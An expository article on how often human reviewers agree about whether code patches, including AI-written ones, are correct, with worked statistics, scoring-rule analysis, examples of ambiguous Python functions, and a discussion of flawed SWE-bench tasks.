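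Gold labels for some of the items make these problems easier to solve. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid-Skene method to combine labels from only two AI classifiers, and took its starting estimates of their error rates from 400 items that people had labelled. A team reviewing code could have experts examine a random sample at length and use the results to estimate every reviewer's error rates. In the example, a thorough check of a few programs that only Ana had rejected would have shown that Ben and Chloe were missing the same faults.

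Finally, the method assumes that every program has one true label. If reviewers disagree about the patched `median` function because the description doesn't cover an empty list, the method treats the disagreement as a reviewer's mistake. It may then report a high probability that the function is correct or incorrect, even though the description supports neither answer.

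## How far do developers agree about the same code?

Developers agree fairly well on whether a patch does the same thing as an accepted fix, but much less when each has to decide what a valid fix requires. The most detailed evidence on the easier question comes from a 2018 experiment by Le and colleagues, in which developers compared patches from older repair tools with the original human fixes.

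Of the 35 developers, 33 worked for two large software companies and two for an educational institution. They had 3.5 years' experience on average and worked mainly in Java. Le and colleagues divided them into seven groups of five, with a similar mix of junior and senior developers in each, and gave everyone in a group the same patches. This works out at 27 patches per person in up to an hour, or at most a little over two minutes per patch.

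All five developers agreed on 118 of the 189 patches (62%). If we ignore "I don't know" answers, the number rises to 155 (82%), and 187 patches had a majority for "correct" or "incorrect". The average kappa between pairs of developers was 0.691 with "I don't know" counted as a label, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.734 without it. Both scores are "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. Le and colleagues compare them with the scores of respected information retrieval collections, in which people judge whether documents are relevant to a search.

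### Doubt and disagreement fell on different patches

From the published counts, we can work out what prevented the developers from agreeing. The table assumes that the two patches without a majority had both "yes" and "no" labels:

| Majority verdict | All five agreed | Only "I don't know" prevented agreement | Some said "yes" and some "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 95 | 37 | 20 | 152 |
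| Correct | 23 | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 118 | 37 | 34 | 189 |

On 37 of the 71 patches without full agreement, at least one developer answered "I don't know" and all the others said the patch was incorrect. Wu and colleagues describe all 71 as having at least one dissenting judgement, but on these 37 no developer contradicted another.

Among the 155 patches without contradictory labels, 85% were incorrect, so an "I don't know" would usually fall on an incorrect patch even if it were not a hesitant "incorrect". If the "I don't know" answers had fallen on 37 of these patches at random, we would expect 31 or 32 of the 37 to be incorrect. The chance of all 37 being incorrect would be about one in a thousand.

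That figure overstates the strength of the evidence because the patches weren't independent. Several tools had often tried to fix the same bug, and one hesitant developer could have given many of the "I don't know" answers. The pattern may also have arisen because developers were unsure about patches that looked unfamiliar, even if they didn't suspect a fault. A correct patch is often almost identical to the human fix, which leaves little to be unsure about. A patch that looks very different is harder to judge, and most such patches in this collection were probably incorrect.

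Le and colleagues counted 44 "I don't know" labels. (They report this as 5.9% of 750 labels, but five labels for each of 189 patches would make 945, of which 44 is 4.7%.) If the count of 44 is right, at least 37 of these labels were on patches that everyone else rejected, and at most seven were on the 34 patches where developers contradicted each other. So when developers disagreed about whether a patch was correct, nearly all of them gave a definite answer.

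Developers also contradicted each other more often on patches that the majority accepted. At least one developer said "no" to 12 of these 35 patches (34%), while at least one said "yes" to 20 of the 152 that the majority rejected (13%). A developer can reject a patch after noticing a single difference from the human fix, even if the difference doesn't matter.

A single agreement score hides this unevenness. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) makes the same point about ratings of code summaries, commit messages and readability. For the summaries, alpha was between 0.50 and 0.75 depending on the criterion, but it fell to about zero or below on the items with the least consensus. Some of that fall is inevitable because those items were chosen for their low agreement. Still, anyone who uses the labels needs to know whether the disagreement is spread across all the code or concentrated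 in a small part of it.

### Time and second thoughts

Developers spent longer on patches when they answered "I don't know" than when they gave a definite answer. Le and colleagues found a Cliff's delta of 0.469, a medium effect. If we ignore ties, this means a random "I don't know" took longer than a random definite answer about 73% of the time. This suggests that developers weren't using the option to skip patches they hadn't tried to understand.

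Developers also spent longer on patches they disagreed about, but the effect was small (delta = 0.178). A patch they disagreed about took longer than one they agreed on in about 59% of comparisons, so a long judging time is a poor way to identify code that reviewers will disagree about.

To find out why people disagreed, Le and colleagues emailed 11 developers who had voted against the majority on a patch and asked them to look at it again, without saying that their answer had been unusual. Of the eight who replied, five changed their answer to match the majority and three kept theirs.

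The five changes suggest that many of the disagreements were slips that a second look would correct. But being asked to reconsider an answer may itself imply that it was wrong. Nobody asked developers in the majority to look again, and some of them might also have changed their minds if asked.

Of the three who did not change their minds, two had rejected patches that the majority accepted. One was unsure about a complex expression, and the other pointed to a small difference that Le and colleagues said others might ignore. The third had accepted a patch that the majority rejected, because it seemed intended to do the same thing as the human fix.

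The third developer may well have been right. The patch was for a function in Apache Commons Lang, a popular Java library, that adds backslashes to text so that it can go into Java or JavaScript code. The function had been putting a backslash before every forward slash, which Java doesn't need. The human fix added a new switch to control this:

```java
case '/':
    if (escapeForwardSlash) {
        out.write('\\');
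    }
```

The repair tool reused a switch that already existed for quotation marks:

```java
case '/':
    if (escapeSingleQuote)
        out.write('\\');
```

The two patches handle forward slashes the same way whenever a program uses the library. In the library's released source code, only the Java and JavaScript versions of the function use these switches, and the Java version turns both off while the JavaScript version turns both on. The patches would differ only if somebody later added a version that turned on one switch without the other. But a developer who compared only these lines would reasonably say that the patches weren't equivalent, because the conditions look different.

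So whether the patches are equivalent depends on whether developers are judging this piece of code by itself or the library as people use it. The question they were asked didn't specify which, and a majority vote couldn't settle which one was meant.

### Tool authors and automatic tests

Researchers who build repair tools had already labelled all 189 patches themselves. There were three groups of them, including one led by Le. Their labels compare with the developers' majority verdicts as follows:

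| Tool authors' label | Developers: incorrect | Developers: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 133 | 2 |
| Correct | 10 | 33 |
| Unknown | 9 | 0 |

The developers' labels match the authors' for 166 of the 187 patches (88.8%), but most of the matches are patches that both groups rejected. A tool's reputation depends on how many bugs it fixes correctly, and the developers rejected 10 of the 43 patches that the authors had called correct (23%). The developers reached no majority on two patches, both of which the authors had also called correct.

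When the developers and the authors both gave a definite answer and disagreed, the authors were more lenient in 10 of 12 cases. We can't tell from this whether the authors favoured their own tools, because they had also labelled competitors' patches. The developers spent longer on patches where their verdict differed from the authors' label (delta 0.278), so some of these were probably just hard to judge.

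The developers judged all nine patches that the authors had marked "unknown" to be incorrect. This resembles the pattern among the developers' own "I don't know" answers, but it is weaker evidence because 81% of all patches were incorrect. Nine patches chosen at random would all be incorrect about 16% of the time.

Le and colleagues also tried two programs that generate tests automatically. DiffTGen searches for inputs on which a patch and the human fix behave differently, and Randoop makes random sequences of calls. DiffTGen found faults in 27 patches and Randoop in 31, or 51 different patches in all. The developers had rejected all 51, but they had also rejected 101 patches in which the tests found no fault. Rejecting the 51 patches and accepting the rest would have matched the developers' verdicts on only 86 of the 187 patches, or 46%.

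The tests still exposed faults in three patches that the tool authors had marked "unknown" and in one they had called correct. A failing test gives a reviewer something definite to check, so it can settle a case that the reviewer couldn't decide by reading the code.

Later test generators have caught a larger share of faults. Wu and colleagues describe one study in which such tools exposed 274 of 381 patches labelled incorrect (72%). They warn against comparing this directly with the earlier result of 51 of 189, because the 189 include correct patches and the two studies used different patches, time limits and ways of labelling.

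In their November 2026 audit, Wu and colleagues also argue that studies should report uncertain labels separately instead of counting them as correct or incorrect without saying so. By that standard, Le and colleagues' decision to publish all three versions of the count still looks good.

### Why students seemed to agree more

In *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), Wang, Wen and colleagues used almost the same design with 27 third-year university students. Three students judged each of the 174 patches and could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The patches again came from tools older than today's language models. The students had two hours for 19 or 20 patches, several times as long per patch as the professionals had.

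All three students agreed on 153 patches (88%), judging 151 correct and two incorrect. Two of the three agreed on another 20, judging 16 correct and four incorrect. One patch had no majority, and the researchers counted it as correct after discussing it.

Panel size accounts for a good part of the difference in agreement between students and professionals, because three people agree more easily than five. If we picked three of the five labels at random for each patch in Le and colleagues' experiment, all three would match for roughly 70% to 77% of the patches, compared with 62% for all five. We therefore can't conclude from the difference that students agree better than professionals.

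The choice of patches probably accounts for most of the rest. Wang and colleagues wanted to study correct patches, so they collected only those that the tools' authors had already labelled correct, and had the students check those labels for mistakes. Of the 177 patches in the final collection, including nine that the students didn't judge, 75% were the same as the human fix. For these, a student only had to notice that the two pieces of code matched.

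Adjusting for chance reverses the comparison. Two students who judged the same patch agreed about 92% of the time, but nearly all their labels were "correct", so we would expect them to agree about 87% or 88% of the time by chance. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for groups, is only about 0.29 to 0.37 for the students, depending on whether their few other labels were "no" or "I don't know". The professionals' score was 0.691, about twice as high. The study had too few incorrect patches to show much about how well the students distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones, and the low kappa doesn't mean that they judged badly.

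The students rejected six (3%) of the 174 patches that tool authors had approved, compared with 23% in Le and colleagues' experiment. The patches in the student study may have been better, since many came from newer tools. Students with no industry experience may also have missed faults, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

### When reviewers set their own standards

Reviewers can agree much less about AI-written patches, at least when they choose their own criteria. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a small study at Google. Three of the researchers looked at five bugs, each with a bug report and the real fix, and separately wrote down what a valid fix had to do. They then judged 52 AI-written patches, all of which passed the test that had originally failed, and could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

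Agreement among the three researchers about the patches had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.31, although all three had seen the same real fixes. Each researcher then judged the patches again using a colleague's requirements. The kappa between each person's first and second answers was only 0.35 to 0.49, so changing the requirements made the researchers disagree with their own earlier answers nearly as much as they had disagreed with each other.

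The three researchers discussed their disagreements and wrote a shared list of requirements for each bug. Three new people used these lists to judge the same 52 patches, and their kappa was 0.66. Some of this improvement may be specific to these patches, because the researchers wrote the lists after seeing what they had disagreed about.

Closer agreement also doesn't guarantee more accurate verdicts. One example list covers a bug where a program reads a variable before giving it a value, and it requires the fix to set the value in the variable's declaration. Reviewers who followed the list strictly would all reject a patch that set the same value in the constructor, the code that runs when an object is created, even though that patch could also fix the bug.

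In a larger test of 115 patches for 48 bugs, three researchers using shared lists of requirements all agreed on 81 patches (70%). This is close to the 70% to 77% we would expect from panels of three in Le and colleagues' experiment. The older question, whether a patch is equivalent to the human fix, may have worked like a shared list because it gave every developer the same standard.

### Agreeing about which program is better

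Some of the largest collections of human judgements about AI-written code record preferences, not verdicts on correctness. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) draws its data from a website where people ask for a program and get versions from two unnamed AI models. The site runs both programs, and the user can try them before voting for one, a tie or "both bad". The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which newer models have since overtaken.

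To check the votes, the researchers gave 470 of the conversations to two experts with more than five years' programming experience. The experts ran all the code and had up to ten minutes for each comparison. They didn't know how the original users had voted.

| Compared | Same vote | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 83.2% | 0.67 |
| First expert and original users | 80.4% | 0.61 |
| Second expert and original users | 86.0% | 0.72 |

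The second expert agreed with the original users slightly more often than with the first expert. So the users' inexperience was probably not the only cause of the remaining disagreement.

The kappas are similar to those for correctness, but these votes record which program people prefer. Suppose two models each write a working median calculator, and one shows a clear message when the list is empty while the other has a more attractive page. Two people can prefer different versions without either being wrong about what the programs do. Zhuo and colleagues found that disagreements often arose when both programs ran but handled input, error messages or user interaction differently.

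People can also agree on a preference when neither program is correct, because a vote for one program means only that it seemed better than the other. Users could reject both programs only by voting "both bad", and they had no way to mark both as correct. The site also had no "unsure" option, so a user who couldn't tell which program was better might have voted for a tie. These votes are useful for ranking models, but we can't convert them into rates of correct code.

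### Looking for "unsure" labels on AI and human answers

We don't know whether programmers are unsure more often about AI-written answers than about human-written ones, or whether they disagree about them more. The ideal study would show programmers both kinds of answer without saying who wrote them, and ask them to mark each one correct, incorrect or unsure. No published survey appears to have done this and reported how often its reviewers agreed. The survey in *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* covered both kinds of answer, but participants skipped questions they didn't know enough to judge.

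In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), people with three to five years' experience judged 1,756 AI-written explanations of bugs and how to fix them. Two people judged each explanation, with the developer's real fix and the failing tests in front of them, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.78. If either was unsure or they disagreed, a third person joined them to reach a consensus. In the end, 1,217 explanations (69.3%) were labeled incorrect. Every explanation received a definite label, so the final labels don't show which ones had been in doubt.

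The other study, *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), did have three labels. An AI system reported places where a program and its written specification didn't match, and five reviewers marked each report as genuine, a false positive or "unable to determine". All five gave a definite answer on 18 of the reports, but they were unanimous on only six of those. On average, two reviewers agreed 61.1% of the time, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.13, not far above chance.

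In Le and colleagues' experiment, excluding the "I don't know" labels removed more than half of the cases without full agreement. Here, reviewers still disagreed about most of the reports on which nobody was unsure. One reason was that they differed on which of the program's existing behaviours the new specification should keep, a question that closer inspection of the code would not have answered.

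## What does an unsure label tell us?

Two reviewers can answer "unsure" for quite different reasons. One may have run out of time, while the other understands the code but can't tell what its author wanted. Ebert, Castor and Novielli identified 30 reasons for confusion in code review and 13 ways developers cope with it. In a survey about correctness, it helps to separate at least five reasons for answering "unsure", because resolving each one takes different information.

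### Five reasons to be unsure

The simplest reason is too little time. This function should find the first position where a new item could go in a sorted list without upsetting the order:

```python
def position(items, new):
    low, high = 0, len(items)
    while low < high:
        middle = (low + high) // 2
        if items[middle] < new:
            low = middle + 1
        else:
            high = middle
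    return low
```

The function is correct. Every item before `low` is smaller than the new one, every item from `high` onwards is at least as large, and the loop stops when `low` and `high` meet. Many programmers could work this out in a few minutes, but probably not in the 25 seconds Huang and colleagues allowed. At work, reviewers who are short of time may approve a change instead of saying they are unsure. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) describes shallow reviews, in which people understood a change only superficially and relied on its tests or other reviewers' expertise.

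Other reviewers have enough time but lack some piece of knowledge:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    """Return whether a year is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar."""
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
```

A reviewer can understand all of this code without knowing whether its leap-year rule is complete. Running the function wouldn't help, because someone who doesn't know whether 2000 was a leap year can't tell whether `False` is correct. They could learn from an encyclopedia that years divisible by 400 are leap years, so the function is wrong about 2000.

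Sometimes the reviewer needs to run the code and can't:

```python
def newest_order(customer):
    """Return the newest order of a customer who has at least one."""
    rows = database.query(
        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? ORDER BY created DESC",
        customer)
    return rows[0]
```

This function gets a customer's orders from a company's database, sorted by the column `created` in descending order, and returns the first. It works if the column holds proper dates. If the column stores the dates as text, the database compares them character by character, so "31/01/2026" comes ahead of "05/12/2026" and the function returns an order from January instead of one from December. The code is the same in both cases, so the reviewer needs to see at least a few rows from the database to decide whether it is correct.

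An unclear specification is a different problem, because neither running the code nor studying it will help:

```python
def remove_duplicates(names):
    """Remove duplicates from a list of names."""
    return sorted(set(names))
```

The function removes duplicates, but it also puts the names in alphabetical order. That would be a serious fault if the list showed who was next in a queue, but might be welcome if the names were for a menu, so the reviewer has to find out what the function is for. Many of the reviewers in *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) did this by reading the original request in their company's issue tracker. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that Ebert and colleagues found the most frequent causes of confusion to be missing reasons for a change, unfamiliar code, and discussion of requirements such as speed or security.

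Finally, a reviewer may have plenty of evidence that points both ways:

```python
def in_range(x, low, high):
    """Return whether x is between low and high, inclusive."""
    return low <= x < high

assert not in_range(10, 1, 10)    # from the project's tests
```

The function contradicts its description, because "inclusive" means that 10 counts as between 1 and 10, but it passes the project's own test. The reviewer needs to know whether the description or the test is out of date, and might learn this from the project's history, the code that calls the function, or a maintainer.

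Human labels and test records can conflict in the same way. In *Decided or Open?*, Nafis (2026) found in the stored results for a benchmark of small Java tasks 170 patches that a reviewer had called correct but had failed at least one recorded run. All 170 passed every test when Nafis reran them twice, so the recorded failures were probably mistakes.

A survey with a single "unsure" button records all five reasons as the same answer. Researchers could separate them by asking each unsure reviewer what they would need in order to decide.

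### Unsure or just not very confident?

*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* offered reviewers an "unsure" option as well as a confidence scale from 1 to 5, so they could answer "correct" with little confidence instead of answering "unsure". An "unsure" answer brought in a third person, but two matching definite answers stood even if both reviewers rated their confidence at 1. Some of the definite labels may therefore have come from people with as much doubt as those who answered "unsure".

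Low confidence also implies a direction, since someone who is 55% sure that a program is correct leans slightly towards "correct". An "unsure" answer might mean 50%, or that the reviewer hasn't formed a view. A reviewer of `in_range` could even answer "unsure" because they are certain that the description and the test conflict. A single scale from "certainly incorrect" to "certainly correct" would place all of these reviewers near the middle.

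Counts of unsure labels understate how much doubt there was. One developer whom Le and colleagues questioned afterwards had rejected a patch while unsure about a complex expression in it, and the study recorded that answer as a definite "no". Researchers can't reliably identify such cases by treating every low-confidence answer as unsure, because programmers in the assertion experiment by Kaufman and colleagues were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

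### When does it pay to answer "unsure"?

The number of unsure labels also depends on what reviewers earn for them. Suppose a survey pays *a* for a right answer, *b* for a wrong one and *c* for "unsure", where *a* is more than *b*. A reviewer whose best answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect to earn *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* by giving it. "Unsure" pays better when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* < *c*

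Rearranging the left side gives *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*), so the condition becomes

*p* < (*c* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

If the only definite answers are "correct" and "incorrect", a reviewer can always pick the more likely one, so *p* is never below 50%. "Unsure" can therefore be the better choice only if the threshold is above 50%, which means *c* must be more than halfway from *b* to *a*.

Many exams give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. The threshold is zero, so a guess never scores less than a blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of AI models work this way, and that this is one reason models still state falsehoods confidently instead of admitting uncertainty. Taking points away for wrong answers raises the threshold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores AI systems that look up documents before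 answering, with one point for a right answer, minus four for a wrong one and zero for declining to answer. The threshold is (0 + 4) / (1 + 4), so a system should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right.

Wen and colleagues paid their reviewers of AI-written programs according to both correctness and stated confidence. The last three columns give the expected payment for a reviewer with a 50%, 75% or 100% chance of being right:

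| Answer (payments in dollars) | If right | If wrong | Expected at 50% | Expected at 75% | Expected at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | 9 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 75% confident | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.50 | 4 |
| Unsure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A reviewer with a 50% chance of being right earns an average of 5 dollars by claiming full confidence, 3 by claiming 75% confidence and 2 by choosing "unsure". Full confidence pays 9 dollars when right and 1 when wrong, so "unsure" pays more on average only if the chance of being right is below 12.5%. That never happens if the reviewer picks the likelier of the two answers. Even a reviewer who hates risk has no financial reason to choose "unsure", because claiming 75% confidence pays the same 2 dollars when wrong and 4 when right.

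The 75% answer also has a lower expected payment than full confidence whenever the chance of being right is above one in six. Yet reviewers chose 75% for many of the wrong programs they accepted. Some may have preferred a safe 2 dollars to the risk of getting only 1, and others may have reported their doubts honestly even though it lowered their expected payment.

Wen and colleagues say they deliberately discouraged the 50% answer, and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities. A low count of unsure labels in their experiment would therefore be weak evidence that reviewers were rarely in doubt. Their comparison between models is less affected, because the payments were the same for both. But since they counted "unsure" as a rejection, a reviewer who moved from "unsure" to "75% correct" added a whole approval, even if their opinion of the program had barely changed.

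### Paying for honest doubt

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a reviewer expects to earn most by reporting the probability they really believe. One such rule starts at 9 dollars and subtracts 8 times the square of the reviewer's error. The error is the difference between the stated probability that the program is correct and the truth, counted as 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. If a reviewer says 75% and the program is correct, the error is 0.25 and the payment is 9 − 8 × 0.0625, or 8.50 dollars. With the same five answers to choose from, the payments are:

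| Answer (payments in dollars) | If right | If wrong | Expected at 50% | Expected at 75% | Expected at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | 9 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 75% confident | 8.50 | 4.50 | 6.50 | 7.50 | 8.50 |
| Unsure | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

"Unsure" is now the best answer when someone's chance of being right is between 50% and 62.5%. An answer of 75% is best from 62.5% to 87.5%, and 100% is best above that.

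The drawback is that someone could answer "unsure" to everything and collect 7 dollars per program without reading any. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) introduces a payment rule that makes this less profitable. Researchers mix in a few questions whose answers they already know. Each right answer to one of these multiplies the reward, "I'm not sure" leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

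Suppose there are three known questions with two possible answers each, the maximum reward is 80 cents, and the researchers want people to answer only when they are more than 75% sure. The reward then starts at 33.75 cents and grows by a third with each right answer. The table compares this with a rule that pays separately for each question and has the same threshold:

| Behaviour on the known questions | Multiplying rewards | Adding rewards |
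|---|---|---|
| All three right | 80 cents | 80 cents |
| "Not sure" every time | 33.75 cents | 60 cents |
| Random guessing (expected reward) | 10 cents | 40 cents |

Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule both encourages people to answer exactly when their confidence is above the threshold and pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted answers are all wrong. The proof assumes that people know how confident they are and try to maximise their expected pay.

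They tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, with nine tasks such as labelling images and transcribing speech. Under the rule, people made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than people who couldn't skip questions and earned a fixed amount per right answer. Some of that difference is expected because people could skip the hard questions. But on the five multiple-choice tasks, majority verdicts were usually more accurate too, even though those verdicts covered all the questions.

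The rule might work less well for code because a reviewer who misses a fault often has no doubts to report, and paying reviewers to admit doubt won't change that.

### Counting unsure verdicts

Suppose reviewers judge 100 AI-written answers and reach 60 verdicts of "correct", 25 of "incorrect" and 15 of "unsure". The share judged correct depends on what researchers do with the 15:

| Treatment of the unsure verdicts | Share correct |
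|---|---|
| Count them as incorrect | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| Leave them out | 60 of 85, or 71% |
| Count each as half correct | 67.5 of 100, or 67.5% |
| Allow for every possibility | between 60% and 75% |

Leaving out the unsure answers gives a good estimate only if they are correct about as often as the others. In Le and colleagues' experiment, "I don't know" labels often went to patches that everyone else rejected, and never to patches that everyone else accepted. If the same were true here, the real share of correct answers would be closer to 60% than to 71%.

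How researchers treat unsure verdicts can also change which of two models looks better. If a second model gets 66 verdicts of "correct", 32 of "incorrect" and two of "unsure", it leads by 66% to 60% when unsure verdicts count as incorrect, but trails by 67% to 71% when researchers leave them out. Depending on how many of the unsure answers are actually correct, the first model could be anywhere from eight points behind to nine points ahead, so these verdicts don't show which is better.

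Nafis applied this reasoning to 16 comparisons between methods of choosing which AI-written patch to show a developer first. The main collection had 55,466 patches that older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote for 488 Java bugs. Only 3.9% of the patches had no label, typically because they had passed the tests and nobody had reviewed them. For each comparison, Nafis calculated the smallest and largest differences possible, depending on what the missing labels were, and called it "decided" if the same method was ahead throughout that range.

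The original labels decided twelve comparisons. The other four compared one method with its closest rivals, so a few patches could change the winner. Counting unlabelled patches as incorrect would have given that method three wins, by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points. But the 3.1-point lead could actually have been anything from a 1.6-point loss to a 4.3-point win. Further checks confirmed all three wins, but the original labels hadn't justified them.

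More tests don't always help, because passing them can't prove a patch correct. Suppose methods A and B are tied except on one bug, for which they chose different unlabelled patches. If both patches fail a new test, the methods tie. If only A's patch fails, B's patch might still be incorrect, so a tie remains possible. To rule out a tie, somebody has to establish that one of the patches is correct.

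Nafis used 34.7 hours of computing time on three rounds of testing that, for this reason, could never have settled one comparison. A further check settled it in 0.8 hours by showing that some patches equivalent to the developer's fix had been wrongly listed as failures.

These ranges allow for missing labels but not for mistakes in the existing ones. Exact copies of the developer's fix should pass the tests, yet the collection listed 10.7% of them as failures. Nafis later decided four comparisons, but two of them would become undecided again if just two labels were wrong.

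### Accuracy and the share answered

Unsure labels cause a similar problem when researchers measure how good reviewers are. Imagine that Dana and Eli each see the same 100 programs:

| | Definite answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| Eli | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |

Skipping the hard programs may be the only reason Dana looks more accurate. If Dana had guessed on the other 40, we would expect about 20 correct guesses, for a total of 74, compared with Eli's 80. Someone who answered one easy question correctly and skipped the rest would have 100% accuracy. Researchers should therefore report the share of programs answered alongside the accuracy. They could also check how well Eli did on the 60 programs that Dana answered.

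Which reviewer is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong label does. If each right label earns one point and each wrong one loses *k* points, Dana scores 54 − 6*k* and Eli scores 80 − 20*k*. Dana scores higher when *k* is above about 1.9.

### What reviewers say they do at work

In ordinary code review, somebody eventually has to decide whether to merge the change. In their survey, Rahman and colleagues asked what practitioners would typically do if part of a change was probably not wrong but they couldn't verify it in time:

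| Most typical action | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for specific evidence before approving | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve it and document the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block it until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |

The remaining 5% or so said it varied. Overall, 41.4% of respondents chose a stricter action for the AI-written change, 46.8% an equally strict one and 11.7% a more lenient one. These figures are self-reported. Respondents also answered matched questions about both kinds of change, which may have encouraged them to draw a contrast.

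A reviewer can reasonably block a change that is probably correct. If merging a faulty change does nine times as much harm as merging a correct one does good, and blocking does neither good nor harm, merging is worthwhile only when the reviewer is more than 90% sure the change is correct. A reviewer who is 80% sure should then block it, whoever wrote it. Most respondents (64.9%) said they start with less trust in AI-written changes, so their confidence in those changes would fall below such a threshold more often.

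If reviewers act as they say they do, merge records don't reliably show what they believed. Counting merged changes as "correct" and blocked ones as "incorrect" would record the same doubt as an approval in some cases and a rejection in others, with more rejections for AI-written code.

Rahman and colleagues also asked what makes AI-written changes harder to approve. Of the 158 people who said they were harder, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, 29.7% unclear intent, 26.6% the size or number of changes, and 15.8% weak or misleading tests and explanations. Better tests might reassure the last group, but they wouldn't show a reviewer why somebody wanted the change.

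## Why do some coding answers split experienced reviewers?

Reviewers who are sure of their answers can still contradict each other, often for one of four reasons. One of them has made a slip, the specification allows two readings, they apply different standards, or only some of them know a rule that the code has to follow. All four disagreements could arise over this function:

```python
def interest(amount, rate, start, end):
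    """Return the simple interest on a short-term loan in pounds."""
    return amount * rate * (end - start).days / 365
```

Here `(end - start).days` is the number of days between the dates `start` and `end`. Banks use a 365-day year for short-term loans in pounds, so the formula is right as long as `rate` is a fraction such as 0.05.

Suppose four reviewers accept the function and a fifth rejects it. The fifth may have misread `.days` as the day of the month, so that a loan from 20 January to 10 March 2026 seems to last 10 − 20 = −10 days, when the function would count 49. A reviewer who rereads or runs the code will correct this kind of mistake. That may be why, when Le and colleagues asked developers to reconsider, five of the eight who replied switched to the majority's answer.

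The fifth reviewer may instead have read the description differently, since it doesn't specify how to write a rate of 5%. If callers write 0.05, the function is correct, but if they write 5, the interest comes out a hundred times too high. Reviewers who assume different formats will keep disagreeing, however often they recheck the code, until someone clarifies the description or finds a line elsewhere in the program that calls the function.

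Reviewers with different standards agree on what the code does but disagree on whether that is acceptable. Python stores ordinary decimal numbers as approximations, so this function's result may be wrong by a tiny fraction of a penny. One reviewer may think the error is too small to matter, while another may reject the code because their team requires an exact number type for all amounts of money.

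Finally, if the description said "dollars" instead of "pounds", the function would be wrong, because banks that lend dollars for short periods usually count 360 days to the year. On a loan of $1 million at 5% for 90 days, the function would return $12,328.77 instead of $12,500. A programmer who has never worked in finance has no reason to question the 365 and won't find the fault by rereading the code. A sign that reviewers lack this knowledge is that they change their answer only after somebody shows them the rule.

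The number of votes on each side doesn't reveal which of these has happened. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of rejecting the correct pound version by mistake, and a 20% chance of knowing the rule that makes the dollar version wrong. For five independent reviewers:

| | Pound version (correct) | Dollar version (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one reviewer rejects it | 33% | 41% |
| The majority is right | 99% | 6% |

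Reviewers often split four to one on both versions, but the lone dissenter is wrong about the pound version and right about the dollar version.

### Requests with two readings

People wrote the problem reports in SWE-bench for colleagues, who could ask what they meant. In 2024, 93 Python developers screened the tasks for OpenAI after passing a test built from 50 tasks that the company's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI counted a problem as serious if any of them gave it a 2 or 3. By that standard, 38.3% of the descriptions were too vague and 61.1% of the tasks had tests that might reject a valid solution.

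These percentages don't show how often the developers agreed. If all three always gave the same answer, each found 38.3% of the descriptions too vague. If no two ever objected to the same description, the average developer found only about 13% too vague. OpenAI released the individual ratings, so other researchers can measure the agreement.

A task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows how two good programmers could reach different verdicts. A user reported that a function accepted a setting called `copy` and then ignored it, and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" A programmer could make the setting work or remove it. The project's developers chose to phase it out, and the test checks for a warning whose exact wording they agreed on in a later discussion. A patch that makes `copy` work would fail the test, even though many readers of the report would expect that fix.

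In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because most of the 138 tasks it audited were flawed. Its model o3 hadn't solved any of these tasks consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned, and 5.1% had other faults. In total, about 82 tasks were flawed, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, although three developers had let each one through.

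In one of them, the original developer fixed three separate problems in a function of SymPy, a mathematics library. The task describes only one of the three, but its tests cover them all. Models often fixed the described problem and still failed the tests.

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was that models had seen some of the answers in training. The tests for a task from Django, a web framework, require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from Django's release notes. A model can therefore pass an unfair test if it has memorized what the developers decided, while a model or person with only the description has to guess.

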